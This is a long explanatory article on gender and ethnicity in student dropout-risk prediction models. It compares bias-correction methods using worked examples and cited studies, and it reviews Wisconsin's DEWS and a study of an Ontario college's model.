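Baker and colleagues also object that a fixed attribute builds in a kind of "demographic destiny". If a school helps its boys and they begin to pass, a model that includes gender will keep adding to every boy's predicted risk. This is a real problem, but retraining on newer results would fix much of it. A model without gender also needs retraining when pupils' chances change.

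The second argument concerns biased outcomes. Baker and colleagues describe a conference talk by researchers whose model predicted course grades better when it included race. Students from a disadvantaged group got lower course grades than others with the same assignment marks and participation. Baker and colleagues argue that the model had learned the instructors' bias, and that telling those instructors the students were at risk might only reinforce it.

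Leaving out race would stop the model from using it directly, but might also make it harder to identify students whom a biased instructor is about to mark down. Those students need help too, starting with fairer marking from the instructor. If the college instead uses the prediction for admissions, reproducing the bias doesn't help identify students who need support, so the argument for leaving race out is much stronger.

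The third argument is that broad categories describe many people badly. In Seattle, nearly 40 percent of the students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so that one category includes students with very different backgrounds. Gender usually divides students into two large groups, so chance patterns are less likely than with small ethnic groups, but students within each gender still vary a lot. A model may underestimate the risk for a girl with failing grades and many absences because most girls do well.

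All three arguments are plausible, but they rest mainly on reasoning and examples. Baker and colleagues themselves propose recording what staff decide when they see such predictions, and measuring staff prejudice before and after several months of use. They also allow exceptions where demographic inputs are less risky, either because little is at stake or because students make the final choice, for example when software suggests colleges to apply to. They want anyone who uses such inputs to justify them and check for harm.

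Cohausz and colleagues also advise removing demographic features in most cases, but they say this does not guarantee a fair model. They point out that the features changed some students' predictions without improving accuracy, and they treat this as evidence of unfairness. That follows only if a student's background should never affect a prediction. Someone who cares more about calibration would ask whether the changed predictions were closer to the students' actual results. Still, if accuracy and the gaps between groups are the same with or without these features, the simpler model is easier to defend to a student who asks why they were flagged.

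### Using gender and keeping it on file

A school can keep gender on file without using it as a model input. Baker et al. and Cohausz et al. oppose most uses of demographic inputs, but both teams want schools to keep the data for audits. If a school deletes the data, the gaps between groups remain, but the school can no longer measure them.

The school can store gender in a separate table, linked by student number, that the auditor can read but the training software can't. The college system in *Fairness Theatre* (2026) includes age, gender, funding source and first-generation status among its 46 inputs. The college could remove these four from the model and keep them for auditing it.

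A school can also use the audit data to test on its own students whether to include gender. It can train the model with and without gender, apply the threshold it uses, and look up what happened to the students whose flags changed. Among the 100 pupils, removing gender added flags for ten girls at a threshold of 0.60 and removed flags from 30 boys at 0.15. A school with spare tutoring hours might want the added flags but object to losing the others.

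If hardly any flags change, as the university results suggest will often happen, the school loses little by leaving gender out. It should repeat the comparison with several random seeds, since even two training runs with identical inputs can flag different students. It should also audit the version it chooses, because Pan and Zhang's neural network treated girls and boys differently only after they had removed gender and ethnicity.

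## Which corrections reduce the gap, and what do they cost?

Leaving gender out of a model often changes little, so researchers have also tried mitigation, meaning corrections designed to shrink the gap between girls and boys. These corrections can change the training data, how the model learns, or how the school uses predicted risks to flag students. In tests on student data, the gap often shrinks with little loss of accuracy, but some tests are so small that one or two students could account for the improvement.

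### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing makes some students count for more than others during training, so that failure becomes equally common in both groups. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, credit the method to the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders. Each student's weight depends on their group and their outcome:

weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

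In the year group of 100 pupils, half are girls and 29 percent fail. If gender and failure were unrelated, 14.5 girls would fail. Only 9 do, so each failing girl counts as 14.5 / 9 = 1.61 pupils.

| | Pupils | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls who fail | 9 | 1.61 | 14.5 |
| Girls who pass | 41 | 0.87 | 35.5 |
| Boys who fail | 20 | 0.73 | 14.5 |
| Boys who pass | 30 | 1.18 | 35.5 |

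Both groups now have a weighted failure rate of 0.29. The school needs to know each pupil's gender to calculate the weights, but it needs a new pupil's gender only if gender is also an input.

If the model uses gender and earlier failure, training with these weights narrows the gap in average predicted risk from 0.22 to 0.05. But the model now overestimates the risk for girls with an earlier failure, predicting 0.65 when 50 percent of them fail, and underestimates it for boys with one, predicting 0.59 when 70 percent of them fail. If the school also leaves gender out of the model, reweighing barely changes the gap, which is 0.09 with the weights and 0.10 without them.

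*Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* (Lin and Stinar, 2026) tested reweighing and three other changes to the training data on four small datasets, using a random forest throughout. SMOTE adds artificial students to balance the numbers of passes and fails, and Fair-SMOTE also balances the numbers of girls and boys. The disparate impact remover adjusts the inputs so that girls and boys have similar values. Each cell gives the gap in flag rates between the genders, then the AUC.

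| Dataset | No correction | Reweighing | Fair-SMOTE | SMOTE | Disparate impact remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics course (714 students) | 0.05, 0.63 | 0.06, 0.70 | 0.07, 0.71 | 0.05, 0.68 | 0.04, 0.89 |
| Portuguese language (649) | 0.09, 0.63 | 0.01, 0.63 | 0.10, 0.58 | 0.14, 0.65 | 0.07, 0.55 |
| Portuguese mathematics (395) | 0.27, 0.58 | 0.04, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.64 | 0.32, 0.63 | 0.02, 0.44 |
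| Higher education (145) | 0.03, 0.77 | 0.04, 0.60 | 0.03, 0.53 | 0.23, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.79 |

The best result came from reweighing on the mathematics data, which cut the gap from 0.27 to 0.04 and slightly raised the AUC. Lin and Stinar write that all four methods reduced bias there, but SMOTE widened the gap in flag rates to 0.32 and improved only the ratio between the rates. The disparate impact remover produced the smallest gap, but its model ranked students worse than guessing would, so the small gap doesn't count as an improvement. Its AUC of 0.89 on the physics data is hard to believe, because adjusting the inputs shouldn't turn a poor model into a very good one.

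The physics and higher education models had hardly any gap to correct. With 145 students, random variation can easily produce a difference of 0.15 in flag rates, so most of the changes in the last row are too small to distinguish from chance.

Opoku and colleagues compared four corrections on data from 25,690 OULAD students: reweighing, removing the protected attribute, the disparate impact remover, and adjusting the predicted risks after the model produced them. For gender, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of passing and failing students classified correctly) stayed at about 0.78 with every method. The original model was more likely to wrongly flag men who passed than women who passed, and the disparate impact remover narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

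The researchers mainly wanted to avoid missing students who were going to fail. But they coded a pass as the positive class, so their main fairness measure compares how often men and women who pass are correctly predicted to pass. A model could do well on this measure and still miss far more failing men than failing women.

### Adding students to the training data

Oversampling adds copies of student records from a small group, or artificial records like them. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, tried it on data from 215 American high-school students taking Advanced Placement statistics, a course that can earn university credit. Students counted as "at risk" if they scored below 3 out of 5 in the final exam. Only 25 of the students were neither white nor Asian, and the researchers copied records from this group at random until it was as large as the group of white and Asian students.

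Accuracy rose, but so did the gap in flag rates between the ethnic groups. The gain in accuracy may not be real, because the researchers seem to have copied students before splitting the data into training and test sets. To match the 190 white and Asian students, each of the other 25 would have to appear seven or eight times, so many students in the test set would also have been in the training set.

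The wider gap is less surprising. Copying students makes a group larger but, unlike reweighing, leaves its failure rate roughly the same, so a model can still learn that the group fails more often.

Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, suggest balancing the training data by behaviour instead of demographics. They reason that a model often works badly for a group because its members study in ways that are rare in that data. Their method clusters students by how they study, such as whether they work regularly or leave everything until late, then adds copies of the data from students in the small clusters. The school doesn't need to know anyone's gender to make this correction, but it does to check whether the correction worked.

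The study tested the idea on 191 students in a university algebra course and 264 middle-school pupils playing a science game. It found that the idea could reduce bias, and that bias did not always affect the smallest groups. The algebra course had about 67 women, and if they failed as often as the men, about 28 of them failed. The gap in true positive rates between women and men would then have a margin of error of about 0.2, so the test could confirm only a very large improvement for women.

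### Penalties and constraints

A model normally learns by making its prediction error as small as possible. Researchers can add a penalty for unequal predictions:

total = prediction error + λ × (girls' average risk − boys' average risk)²

The number λ determines how much the gap matters compared with the error. For the 100 pupils, if the prediction error is the average squared error and the model uses gender and earlier failure, the remaining gap is:

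gap = 0.22 / (1 + 4λ)

Setting λ to 0.25 halves the gap from 0.22 to 0.11, and setting λ to 1 reduces it to 0.04. A strict constraint requires a gap of zero, and the most accurate way to satisfy it is to add 0.11 to every girl's predicted risk and subtract 0.11 from every boy's.

The table compares the models for the 100 pupils. Each pair of risks is for pupils without and with an earlier failure.

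| Model | Girls' risks | Boys' risks | Gap in average risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gender, no correction | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Without gender | 0.14, 0.63 | 0.14, 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| With gender, reweighed | 0.17, 0.65 | 0.13, 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| With gender, equal averages required | 0.21, 0.61 | 0.09, 0.59 | 0 | 0.71 |

Requiring equal average predicted risk for boys and girls gives boys a lower risk than girls with the same record, although boys fail more often. More boys in this dataset have an earlier failure, so any model that gave boys and girls with the same record the same risk would give boys a higher average.

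At a threshold of 0.30, all four models flag the same 30 pupils, so the corrections don't change who is flagged. At 0.60, the uncorrected model flags 20 boys, 14 of whom fail, while each corrected model flags no boys and 10 girls, 5 of whom fail. A school that corrects its predicted risks therefore has to check separately which pupils the model flags.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other:

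1. The student model predicts who will fail.
2. A second model, the adversary, tries to work out each student's gender from those predictions.
3. The adversary's settings change so that it identifies gender more accurately.
4. The student model's settings change so that it predicts failure well but makes the adversary's task harder.
5. The two models repeat these steps many times.

The student model minimizes:

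total = prediction error − λ × adversary's error

The minus sign means the total falls when the adversary does worse. As with a penalty, a larger λ puts more weight on fairness.

Adversarial training can be stricter than requiring equal averages. In the last row of the table above, the averages are equal, but each of the four risks belongs to only one gender, so an adversary that can learn any pattern would identify every pupil's gender. With only these two inputs, the student model would have to give all 100 pupils the same risk to keep such an adversary from learning anything about their gender. In practice, λ is small enough that the model stops well short of that.

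Two teams tried the method on the Portuguese school data. *Beyond Performance* (Kesgin, Kiraz and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a logistic regression, with gender and school as the protected attributes. *Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Hou and Chen, 2026) combined it with a fairness penalty and a resampling method in a boosted-tree model. Hou and Chen's adversarial step splits the information about each pupil into a part that helps predict grades and a part that reveals gender or background.

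| | Gap in flag rates | Gap in error rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesgin and colleagues | 0.048 to 0.021 | 0.298 to 0.180 (gaps in both error rates, added) | Down 1.8 percentage points |
| Hou and Chen, gender | 0.12 to 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.03 (passing pupils wrongly flagged) | 0.86 to 0.85 |

Kesgin and colleagues measured these seemingly good trade-offs on a test set of only 79 pupils. If about 37 of them were boys, as the mathematics file suggests, changing the prediction for one boy moves the boys' flag rate by 0.027, which is the entire improvement in flag rates. The improvement in error rates amounts to one or two pupils. The results were consistent across five random seeds, but repeating the test this way doesn't increase the number of pupils.

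The targets set in advance were gaps of at most 0.05 in flag rates and 0.10 in error rates. The uncorrected model already met the flag-rate target, and the corrected model still missed the error-rate target by a wide margin. Flag rates differed by 0.35 between some combinations of gender and mother's education, far more than between girls and boys overall, although such small subgroups can differ a lot by chance.

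Hou and Chen held back a fifth of each file for testing, or about 79 mathematics records and 130 Portuguese-language records. In test sets of that size, a gap of 0.12 could arise by chance. They report a statistically significant improvement but don't explain how many independent measurements the significance test compared. Repeated runs on the same few hundred pupils would show only that the method reliably changes the predictions for those pupils. Their abstract gives different figures, a fall from 15.3 to 4.2 percent.

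The most useful experiment removed one part of the method at a time. Removing the penalty returned the gender gap to 0.12, the same as with no correction, while removing the adversary left it at 0.08. The adversary therefore helped only in combination with the penalty. The penalty is also much simpler to build, so a school that wants to try a correction during training could reasonably start with it alone.

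### Different thresholds for girls and boys

The most direct correction is to keep the model unchanged and use a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a school wants to find the same share of failing girls as of failing boys. It currently flags every student with an earlier failure, which finds 56 percent of the girls who fail and 70 percent of the boys who do.

With detailed risk estimates, the school could lower the girls' threshold until the two rates match. But in the year group of 100, the 40 girls without an earlier failure all have the same risk, so the school would have to flag 13 of them at random, and only one or two of those would fail. The false positive rate for girls would rise from 0.12 to 0.41.

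The school could also make the rates equal by flagging only 16 of the 20 boys with an earlier failure. This needs no extra tutors, but nobody gains from it, and about three boys who are going to fail lose their help. If an audit reports only the gap, this change looks like an improvement, so the school should also publish each group's rate before and after the change.

Separate thresholds require the school to know each student's gender when it decides whom to flag, so it can't keep gender in a table only the auditor can read. It also has to choose a threshold for students whose gender isn't recorded, and be ready to explain why a girl with a risk of 25 percent got a flag and a boy with the same risk didn't.

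After oversampling, Cheng and colleagues used thresholds of this kind for the two ethnic groups in the statistics course. The gap in flag rates fell at all three points in the course, but accuracy fell slightly at the first two, and the gap in precision tended to grow. The original data would give a test set of about 54 students, of whom only about six would be neither white nor Asian. The researchers' significance tests compare four models tested on the same students, so they can't show that the result would hold in another class.

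After the first assignment, the uncorrected models found on average only 32 percent of the at-risk students. A school using models this weak would probably help more students by improving the models than by closing the gap.

Correcting risks after a model has predicted them can fail even with plenty of data. Opoku and colleagues tried a method that adjusts each group's risks to bring the groups' error rates together. For age, disability and neighbourhood deprivation, it had lower accuracy and larger gaps than the other corrections.

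### What happens to the inputs and explanations

The disparate impact remover compares each student's scores with those of others of the same gender and moves all the scores onto a common scale. In the hypothetical school that predicts maths from reading, girls average 72 in reading and boys 65, with the same spread. The remover would subtract 3.5 points from every girl's reading score and add 3.5 to every boy's, so that both groups average 68.5.

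A model trained on the adjusted scores flags 17 percent of both girls and boys. With the original reading scores and no gender input, it flagged 10 percent of girls and 21 percent of boys. The typical error also falls, from 11.2 to 10.3 points. Fairness and accuracy can therefore improve together when an input is misleading about one gender, as reading is here. But the model still misses many girls, since 30 percent of them actually score below 55. The school also needs each new student's gender to adjust the score, and a teacher who looks at the model's inputs will see the adjusted reading score instead of the student's actual one.

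Reweighing does not alter any records, but it changes what the model learns about the pupils. Among the 100 pupils, weighting raises the share of girls with an earlier failure from 20 to 25 percent and lowers the share of boys with one from 40 to 34 percent.

Lin and Stinar used the Wasserstein distance to measure how much each correction changed the data. This is roughly how far the values of an input would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. On average, reweighing changed the data most and the disparate impact remover least. They found no relation between the size of the change and the reduction in bias, so a school can't assume that a more drastic correction works better. With only four methods and four datasets, they could have missed a weak relation.

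Corrections can also reverse the direction of gender's effect in a model's explanation. In the uncorrected model, being male adds 0.08 to the risk of a boy with an earlier failure. After the constraint makes the averages equal, being male subtracts 0.03. This reduction comes from the constraint, but a tutor might take it to mean that boys at the school tend to do better than girls with the same record, when they do worse.

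Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value would not show the reversal, because absolute values ignore sign. Gender's value falls only from 0.065 to 0.045, and earlier failure still ranks first with 0.191. In the signed values, earlier failure still raises the average boy's risk by 0.09 compared with the average girl's, but gender now lowers it by the same amount.

Corrections can also change how a model's features rank in importance. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, compared SHAP feature rankings before and after requiring similar error rates for Black people and others. They used two medical datasets and the COMPAS data on reoffending, so their results may not carry over to schools. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.57 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings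 changed least for logistic regression, with correlations of 0.89 or more, and most for neural networks.

One neural network used seven inputs to predict urinary infections in young children, and its correlation was 0.61. Swapping the first and fourth inputs, along with two neighbouring pairs, would give about the same value. Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining alone can reorder inputs, and the experiment did not include a comparison with models retrained without the constraint. Some of the changes may therefore be unrelated to fairness.

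The same network met the fairness condition by flagging almost nobody, much like the model that predicted every American law student would pass. After the correction, it detected 1 percent of infections, down from 53 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 0.75 to 0.64.

A school that corrects its model should produce new explanations and tell staff about the correction. Otherwise a tutor may treat an adjustment as a fact about the student.

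### Can equal flags withhold help?

Gardner and colleagues rejected demographic parity (equal flag rates across groups) because it stops a school from directing more help to the group that needs it more. Anderson and Visweswaran consider it "rarely appropriate" in medicine and criminal justice because the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

The size of the loss is easy to calculate for the 100 pupils. Suppose the school has 30 tutoring places and gives spare places for girls to girls without an earlier failure, chosen at random:

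| How the school fills 30 places | Girls and boys flagged | Failing girls found (of 9) | Failing boys found (of 20) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an earlier failure | 10 and 20 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Equal true positive rates | 13 and 17 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Equal flag rates | 15 and 15 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 16 |

On average, equal flag rates give places to 3.5 fewer failing boys and 0.5 more failing girls. It is hard to see why anyone would choose this if the failure rates are accurate.

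One reply is that the school has picked the wrong kind of equality. Equal true positive rates account for the higher failure rate among boys, who still get 17 of the 30 places. This correction still has a downside, though a smaller one, because the model has too little information to find the remaining girls. Homework or attendance data might show which girls without an earlier failure are struggling, so the school could find more of them without taking places from boys at higher risk.

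A stronger reply is that the failure rates may reflect unfair marking. If harsh marking explained all of the boys' extra failures, girls and boys would need academic help equally often, and equal flag rates would be much easier to defend. Verger and colleagues recommend demographic parity in such cases. But a school should check its marking first, because if it wrongly assumes the marking is unfair, it will take tutoring away from boys who need it.

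The objection also depends on the assumption that being flagged is good for a student. Cheng and colleagues think missing a student who needs help usually does more harm than flagging one who doesn't, but warn that flagging one group too often can lead to excessive surveillance and repeated, unnecessary remedial work.

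## What happened when schools and colleges used such models?

Few early warning systems have had a detailed public evaluation, and even fewer have had one that reports results by gender. The two closest cases are from Wisconsin and Ontario. Wisconsin scored its middle-school students for a decade, and researchers later compared the scores with which students graduated. In Ontario, researchers used a college's records to rebuild its system and tested corrections on the copy. Both systems used gender as an input, but neither study shows what would happen if only gender were removed.

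### A statewide score in Wisconsin

In 2011, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling school districts. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), the governor instead cut state education funding by nearly $800 million. The department looked for a technical solution and began piloting its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012.

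DEWS gives each student in grades six to nine a score from 0 to 100, which is their estimated chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. According to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), its inputs include gender, ethnicity, disability, whether the student is still learning English, and whether the family's income is low enough for free or cheaper school lunches. The system also uses attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, and facts about the student's year group, such as the share who aren't white.

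Schools would have struggled to learn this from the state. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists attendance, suspensions, school moves and test scores, but describes the other inputs only as the school attended and "a combination of student demographic attributes". The Markup found that the department's guide for schools doesn't mention race, gender or lunch status either.

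A student gets the high-risk label if the score is below 78.5 even after the system adds a margin of error, usually about 3 points. Perdomo and colleagues compared the labels with what happened to about 215,000 eighth-graders. Their rounded figures give roughly this result for every 1,000 students:

| Label | Students | Graduate on time | Don't graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
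| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

About half of the students who didn't graduate on time had been labeled high risk, and about 70 percent of the students with that label did graduate. The Markup put that share at nearly three quarters and counted all of these labels as wrong. That is harsh, because a student with a score of 70 gets the label even though the system predicts that the student will graduate. But a teacher who sees "high risk" in red next to a name may well assume the student's chances are worse than that.

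The scores were also far too pessimistic. According to the department's page, a score of 60 means that 60 percent of similar students graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that 80 percent of non-white students with scores of about 60 graduated, as did 80 percent of white students with scores of only about 35.

### Who got the false alarms?

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about white students, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions weren't fair. Perdomo and colleagues raise the seemingly opposite concern that a school that helped the lowest scorers first would favor white students, whom DEWS scored lower than equally at-risk non-white students.

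Both can be true if The Markup's comparison is of false positive rates. Black and Hispanic students in Wisconsin graduate on time less often (71 and 82 percent in 2022, compared with 94 percent of white students), so more of them get low scores. Some invented but plausible figures show how this works:

| | Non-white students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 80% | 94% |
| Flagged | 30% | 6% |
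| Flagged students who graduate | 65% | 75% |
| Graduates who were flagged (false positive rate) | 24% | 5% |

Non-white graduates are about five times as likely as white graduates to have been flagged, yet flags are more often correct for non-white students, the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. Perdomo and colleagues want developers to fix the mismatch between scores and actual graduation rates, but doing so would probably flag relatively more non-white students and widen the gap in false positive rates. The state would have had to decide which problem mattered more, and that depends on what schools do with a flag.

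The researchers plotted the same comparison for boys and girls but did not discuss it, so the public evidence on false alarms in Wisconsin is almost entirely about ethnicity.

### What schools did with the labels

School counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first, but many schools had little idea what to do with them. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" a district superintendent told The Markup. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom, so a false alarm could harm a student.

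It isn't clear how many schools used the system. Of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey, 38 percent said they used it, while login records show that about two thirds of all districts opened the scores at least once a year. The survey covered less than a fifth of the districts, and a single login doesn't mean that anyone acted on the scores.

Students interviewed by The Markup hadn't known that DEWS existed and called its high-risk labels stigmatizing and discouraging. When asked whether the system was racist, a department spokesperson said, "It's math that reflects our systems." The spokesperson argued that the education system is racist and that the state needs such tools to deal with that. In a report by PBS Wisconsin, the department said that DEWS uses the past to predict the future so that schools can change course. This is a fair defence of making predictions,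 but it doesn't address the complaint about unequal errors.

The state withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS, and a similar system for college readiness, to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. It didn't mention fairness in the letter. About three weeks earlier, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had used Wisconsin as an example in a report on civil rights law, as García Mathewson (2023) reported in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. In August 2026, the department still said on its page that it was evaluating the system's future.

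### Did a high-risk label help?

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which treats the cut-off as a natural experiment. Two students whose scores fall just on either side of the cut-off are almost equally likely to graduate, but one is labeled high risk and the other moderate risk. If the high-risk label leads to useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off.

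Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a lot or not at all. Including students further from the cut-off halved the estimate to 2.4 points. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had no effect on students it labelled high risk, but the published estimates are too imprecise to show whether it had one.

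The label's estimated effect for girls was zero, based on 782 girls, with an interval from −10 to 10 points. That interval easily includes the result for all students, so the estimate is only weak evidence that the label helped boys alone.

The comparison also covers only the difference between a high and a moderate label, for students near the cut-off. It can't show whether DEWS helped the students with the very lowest scores, whom a counsellor would probably have noticed anyway. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Even a clearer result therefore could not have shown which kind of help worked.

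Perdomo and colleagues report that randomized trials of other systems have found little benefit. One trial assigned about half of 73 schools in the American Midwest to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. The schools had significant trouble putting the system into practice, which may partly explain the weak result. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

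### Flagging schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one boosted-tree model on everything and another only on facts about each student's school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. The second model knew nothing about the individual student, including gender, ethnicity, grades and attendance. The researchers tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11 percent whom each model ranked as most at risk:

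| | All inputs | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | Nearly 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores | 1.1 standard deviations below the mean | 0.7 below |

The researchers conclude that the simpler model would direct help just as well, but that depends on how help affects students' chances of graduating. Each model flags about 4,400 students. If help raises every flagged student's chance of graduating by 5 points, both models produce 220 extra graduates. If help instead works for one in eight of the flagged students who would otherwise not graduate, the full model produces about 215 extra graduates and the simpler one 175, because the full model flags about 1,700 such students and the simpler one about 1,400. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate. The students flagged by the simpler model have better attendance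 and scores, so they might also be easier to help.

The gender difference is large. If half the students are boys, the full model flags about 14 percent of boys and 8 percent of girls, while the simpler model flags about 12 and 10 percent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gender input, because the researchers also removed attendance, test scores and suspensions, and boys may have had worse records on these. The researchers say only that such an unequal distribution of help needs an explanation.

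Removing individual data doesn't remove ethnicity either, because the simpler model still uses the share of non-white students in the year group and in the district. In a state as segregated as Wisconsin, those shares reveal a lot. Five high schools, where more than two thirds of the students are Black or Hispanic, account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts.

The main drawback is that the simpler model won't flag a struggling student in a successful district. For about 10 percent of the test students, the full model predicted less than a 90 percent chance of graduating, but the simpler model didn't flag them. In return, the state could spend the money on things like smaller classes, which flagging individual students can't provide. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a former Milwaukee student similarly suggested using the statistics to improve the places where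 risk is high instead of labelling children.

### An Ontario college that couldn't open its model

Many colleges buy their models under contracts that usually forbid them to inspect or retrain the models. *Fairness Theatre*, by Kelly McConvey and three colleagues, examines what these colleges can still do about unequal predictions. The researchers had 168,550 records of new students at a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a boosted-tree model on the same data and treated it as if they had no access to its workings. Like the original, the model had age and gender among its inputs.

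The outcome was whether a student completed the programme in the permitted time. Students who withdrew, failed or transferred elsewhere, even to a university, all counted as unsuccessful.

The paper treats "predicted to succeed" as the positive result, so its false positive is a struggling student whom the model missed. With "at risk" as the positive class, that student is a false negative, and the results for 42,138 test students are:

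| Group | Students | Flag rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20,830 | 12% | 44% | 3% |
| Men | 21,266 | 23% | 59% | 7% |
| Gender unknown | 42 | 55% | 71% | 33% |
| Under 25 | 29,114 | 21% | 57% | 6% |
| 25 to 35 | 8,078 | 9% | 38% | 2% |
| Over 35 | 4,168 | 9% | 33% | 3% |
| Domestic | 24,400 | 24% | 56% | 8% |
| International | 17,738 | 8% | 44% | 2% |

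The model missed 56 percent of the women who didn't succeed and 41 percent of the men who didn't. The published rates imply that about 22 percent of women and 31 percent of men were unsuccessful. Men were therefore more likely to need help, but the model missed almost as many unsuccessful women (about 2,500) as unsuccessful men (about 2,650).

An advisor would be unlikely to notice the difference, because it is among the students who weren't flagged. By the same calculation, 78 percent of flagged women and 79 percent of flagged men were unsuccessful, so the flags look equally reliable. Older students fare even worse, since the model missed two thirds of those over 35 who didn't succeed.

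The "gender unknown" group combines non-binary students with those whose gender nobody recorded. The model flagged 6 of the 18 students in this group who completed their programmes. That share is worrying, but with so few students the true rate could be from about 12 to 57 percent.

These figures describe the copy of the college's system, and the researchers couldn't check how closely it matches the real one. They expect the real system to have the same general problems, but not exactly the same rates.

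### Six corrections from outside the model

McConvey and colleagues tested six corrections that change the flags without changing the model. They had to adapt several, so the results don't necessarily apply to the original methods. A seventh could handle only two groups at a time and would have taken months to run on the college's data. Each pair of figures in the table lists women first, then men.

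| Correction | Flag rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% and 23% | 44% and 59% | 3% and 7% |
| One new threshold for everyone (GetFair) | 10% and 20% | 39% and 55% | 2% and 5% |
| Separate adjustment of each group's risks (decoupled classifiers) | No change | No change | No change |
| Changing borderline predictions by group (reject option) | 16% and 28% | 50% and 66% | 6% and 11% |
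| Reversing predictions with high "bias scores" (MBS) | 4% and 9% | 16% and 27% | 0.2% and 0.5% |
| Reversing predictions that seem to depend on gender (bias mitigation) | No change | No change | No change |
| Separate thresholds to flag half of each group (GBCP) | 51% and 52% | 88% and 88% | 41% and 37% |

MBS shows that a correction can improve a fairness measure and still serve students badly. It was meant to equalize false positive rates, and it cut the gap between women and men from 3.5 points to 0.3. But it did this by removing most of the flags, including those on about 3,400 students who were going to be unsuccessful. The result would look like a great improvement on a dashboard that showed only the gap, which is what the researchers mean by "fairness theatre".

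The last method made flag rates almost equal across groups by flagging half the college's students, when advisors could handle perhaps 8 to 25 percent. The researchers chose the target of one half. Flagging about 18 percent of each group, close to the model's overall rate, would also have equalized flag rates and stayed within advisors' capacity. The result therefore counts much more against the target than against the method.

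### When the smallest group counts as disadvantaged

Two of the corrections, the reject option and bias mitigation, depend on which group is labelled disadvantaged. In the researchers' versions, the software treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and "not flagged" as the favourable result. When the groups were domestic and international students, it therefore removed some of the international students' flags, although they already had far fewer than domestic students.

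The reject option, a bias mitigation method, widened the gap in flag rates from 16 to 21 percentage points. It reversed 706 predictions, all for international students, whose true positive rate fell from 44 to 23 percent. Repeating the procedure with 20 random seeds did not change the results, because the software chose the group by counting students.

The paper describes both corrections as favouring a group that was already advantaged. That is right if being flagged stigmatises a student. But if a flag brings help, international students were at a disadvantage from the start, because the model missed more of those who struggled. In that case, the software picked the right group to help but harmed it by removing flags that its members needed.

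The researchers also tried defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the highest flag rate, but bias mitigation then changed nothing. The reject option removed flags from domestic students and added some for international students, which brought their true positive rates to 50 and 54 percent, respectively. This was the fairest result by that measure, but the model flagged about 500 fewer struggling domestic students and only about 280 more struggling international students.

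### What to ask a vendor

An institution should ask for the complete list of inputs, including facts about a student's school or neighbourhood, and whether the vendor trains separate models for different groups. Wisconsin's phrase about demographic attributes would not be an acceptable substitute for the list of inputs. The Ontario researchers trained separate models for domestic and international students, as the college does, so residency can affect every prediction without being a column in the data.

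The vendor should supply the flag rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for each group, at the threshold the institution will use, along with the number of students each figure is based on. It should also state which outcome it counts as positive. After a year or two the institution can audit the flags itself, but only if the contract lets it keep the scores.

Only the vendor can retrain the model without gender, so before signing a contract, the institution should ask the vendor to compare the model's results with and without it. The comparison should show how many flags change and what happened to those students. This information is missing for both Wisconsin and Ontario. If the vendor offers a fairness correction, it should also show each group's rates before and after the correction and explain how the software determines which group to favour.

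If the product explains its predictions, the institution should ask how often the main reasons given for a student's prediction change when the vendor retrains the model. Wisconsin trained new models every year for every grade, and the importance of gender could have shifted each time even if the students had not changed.

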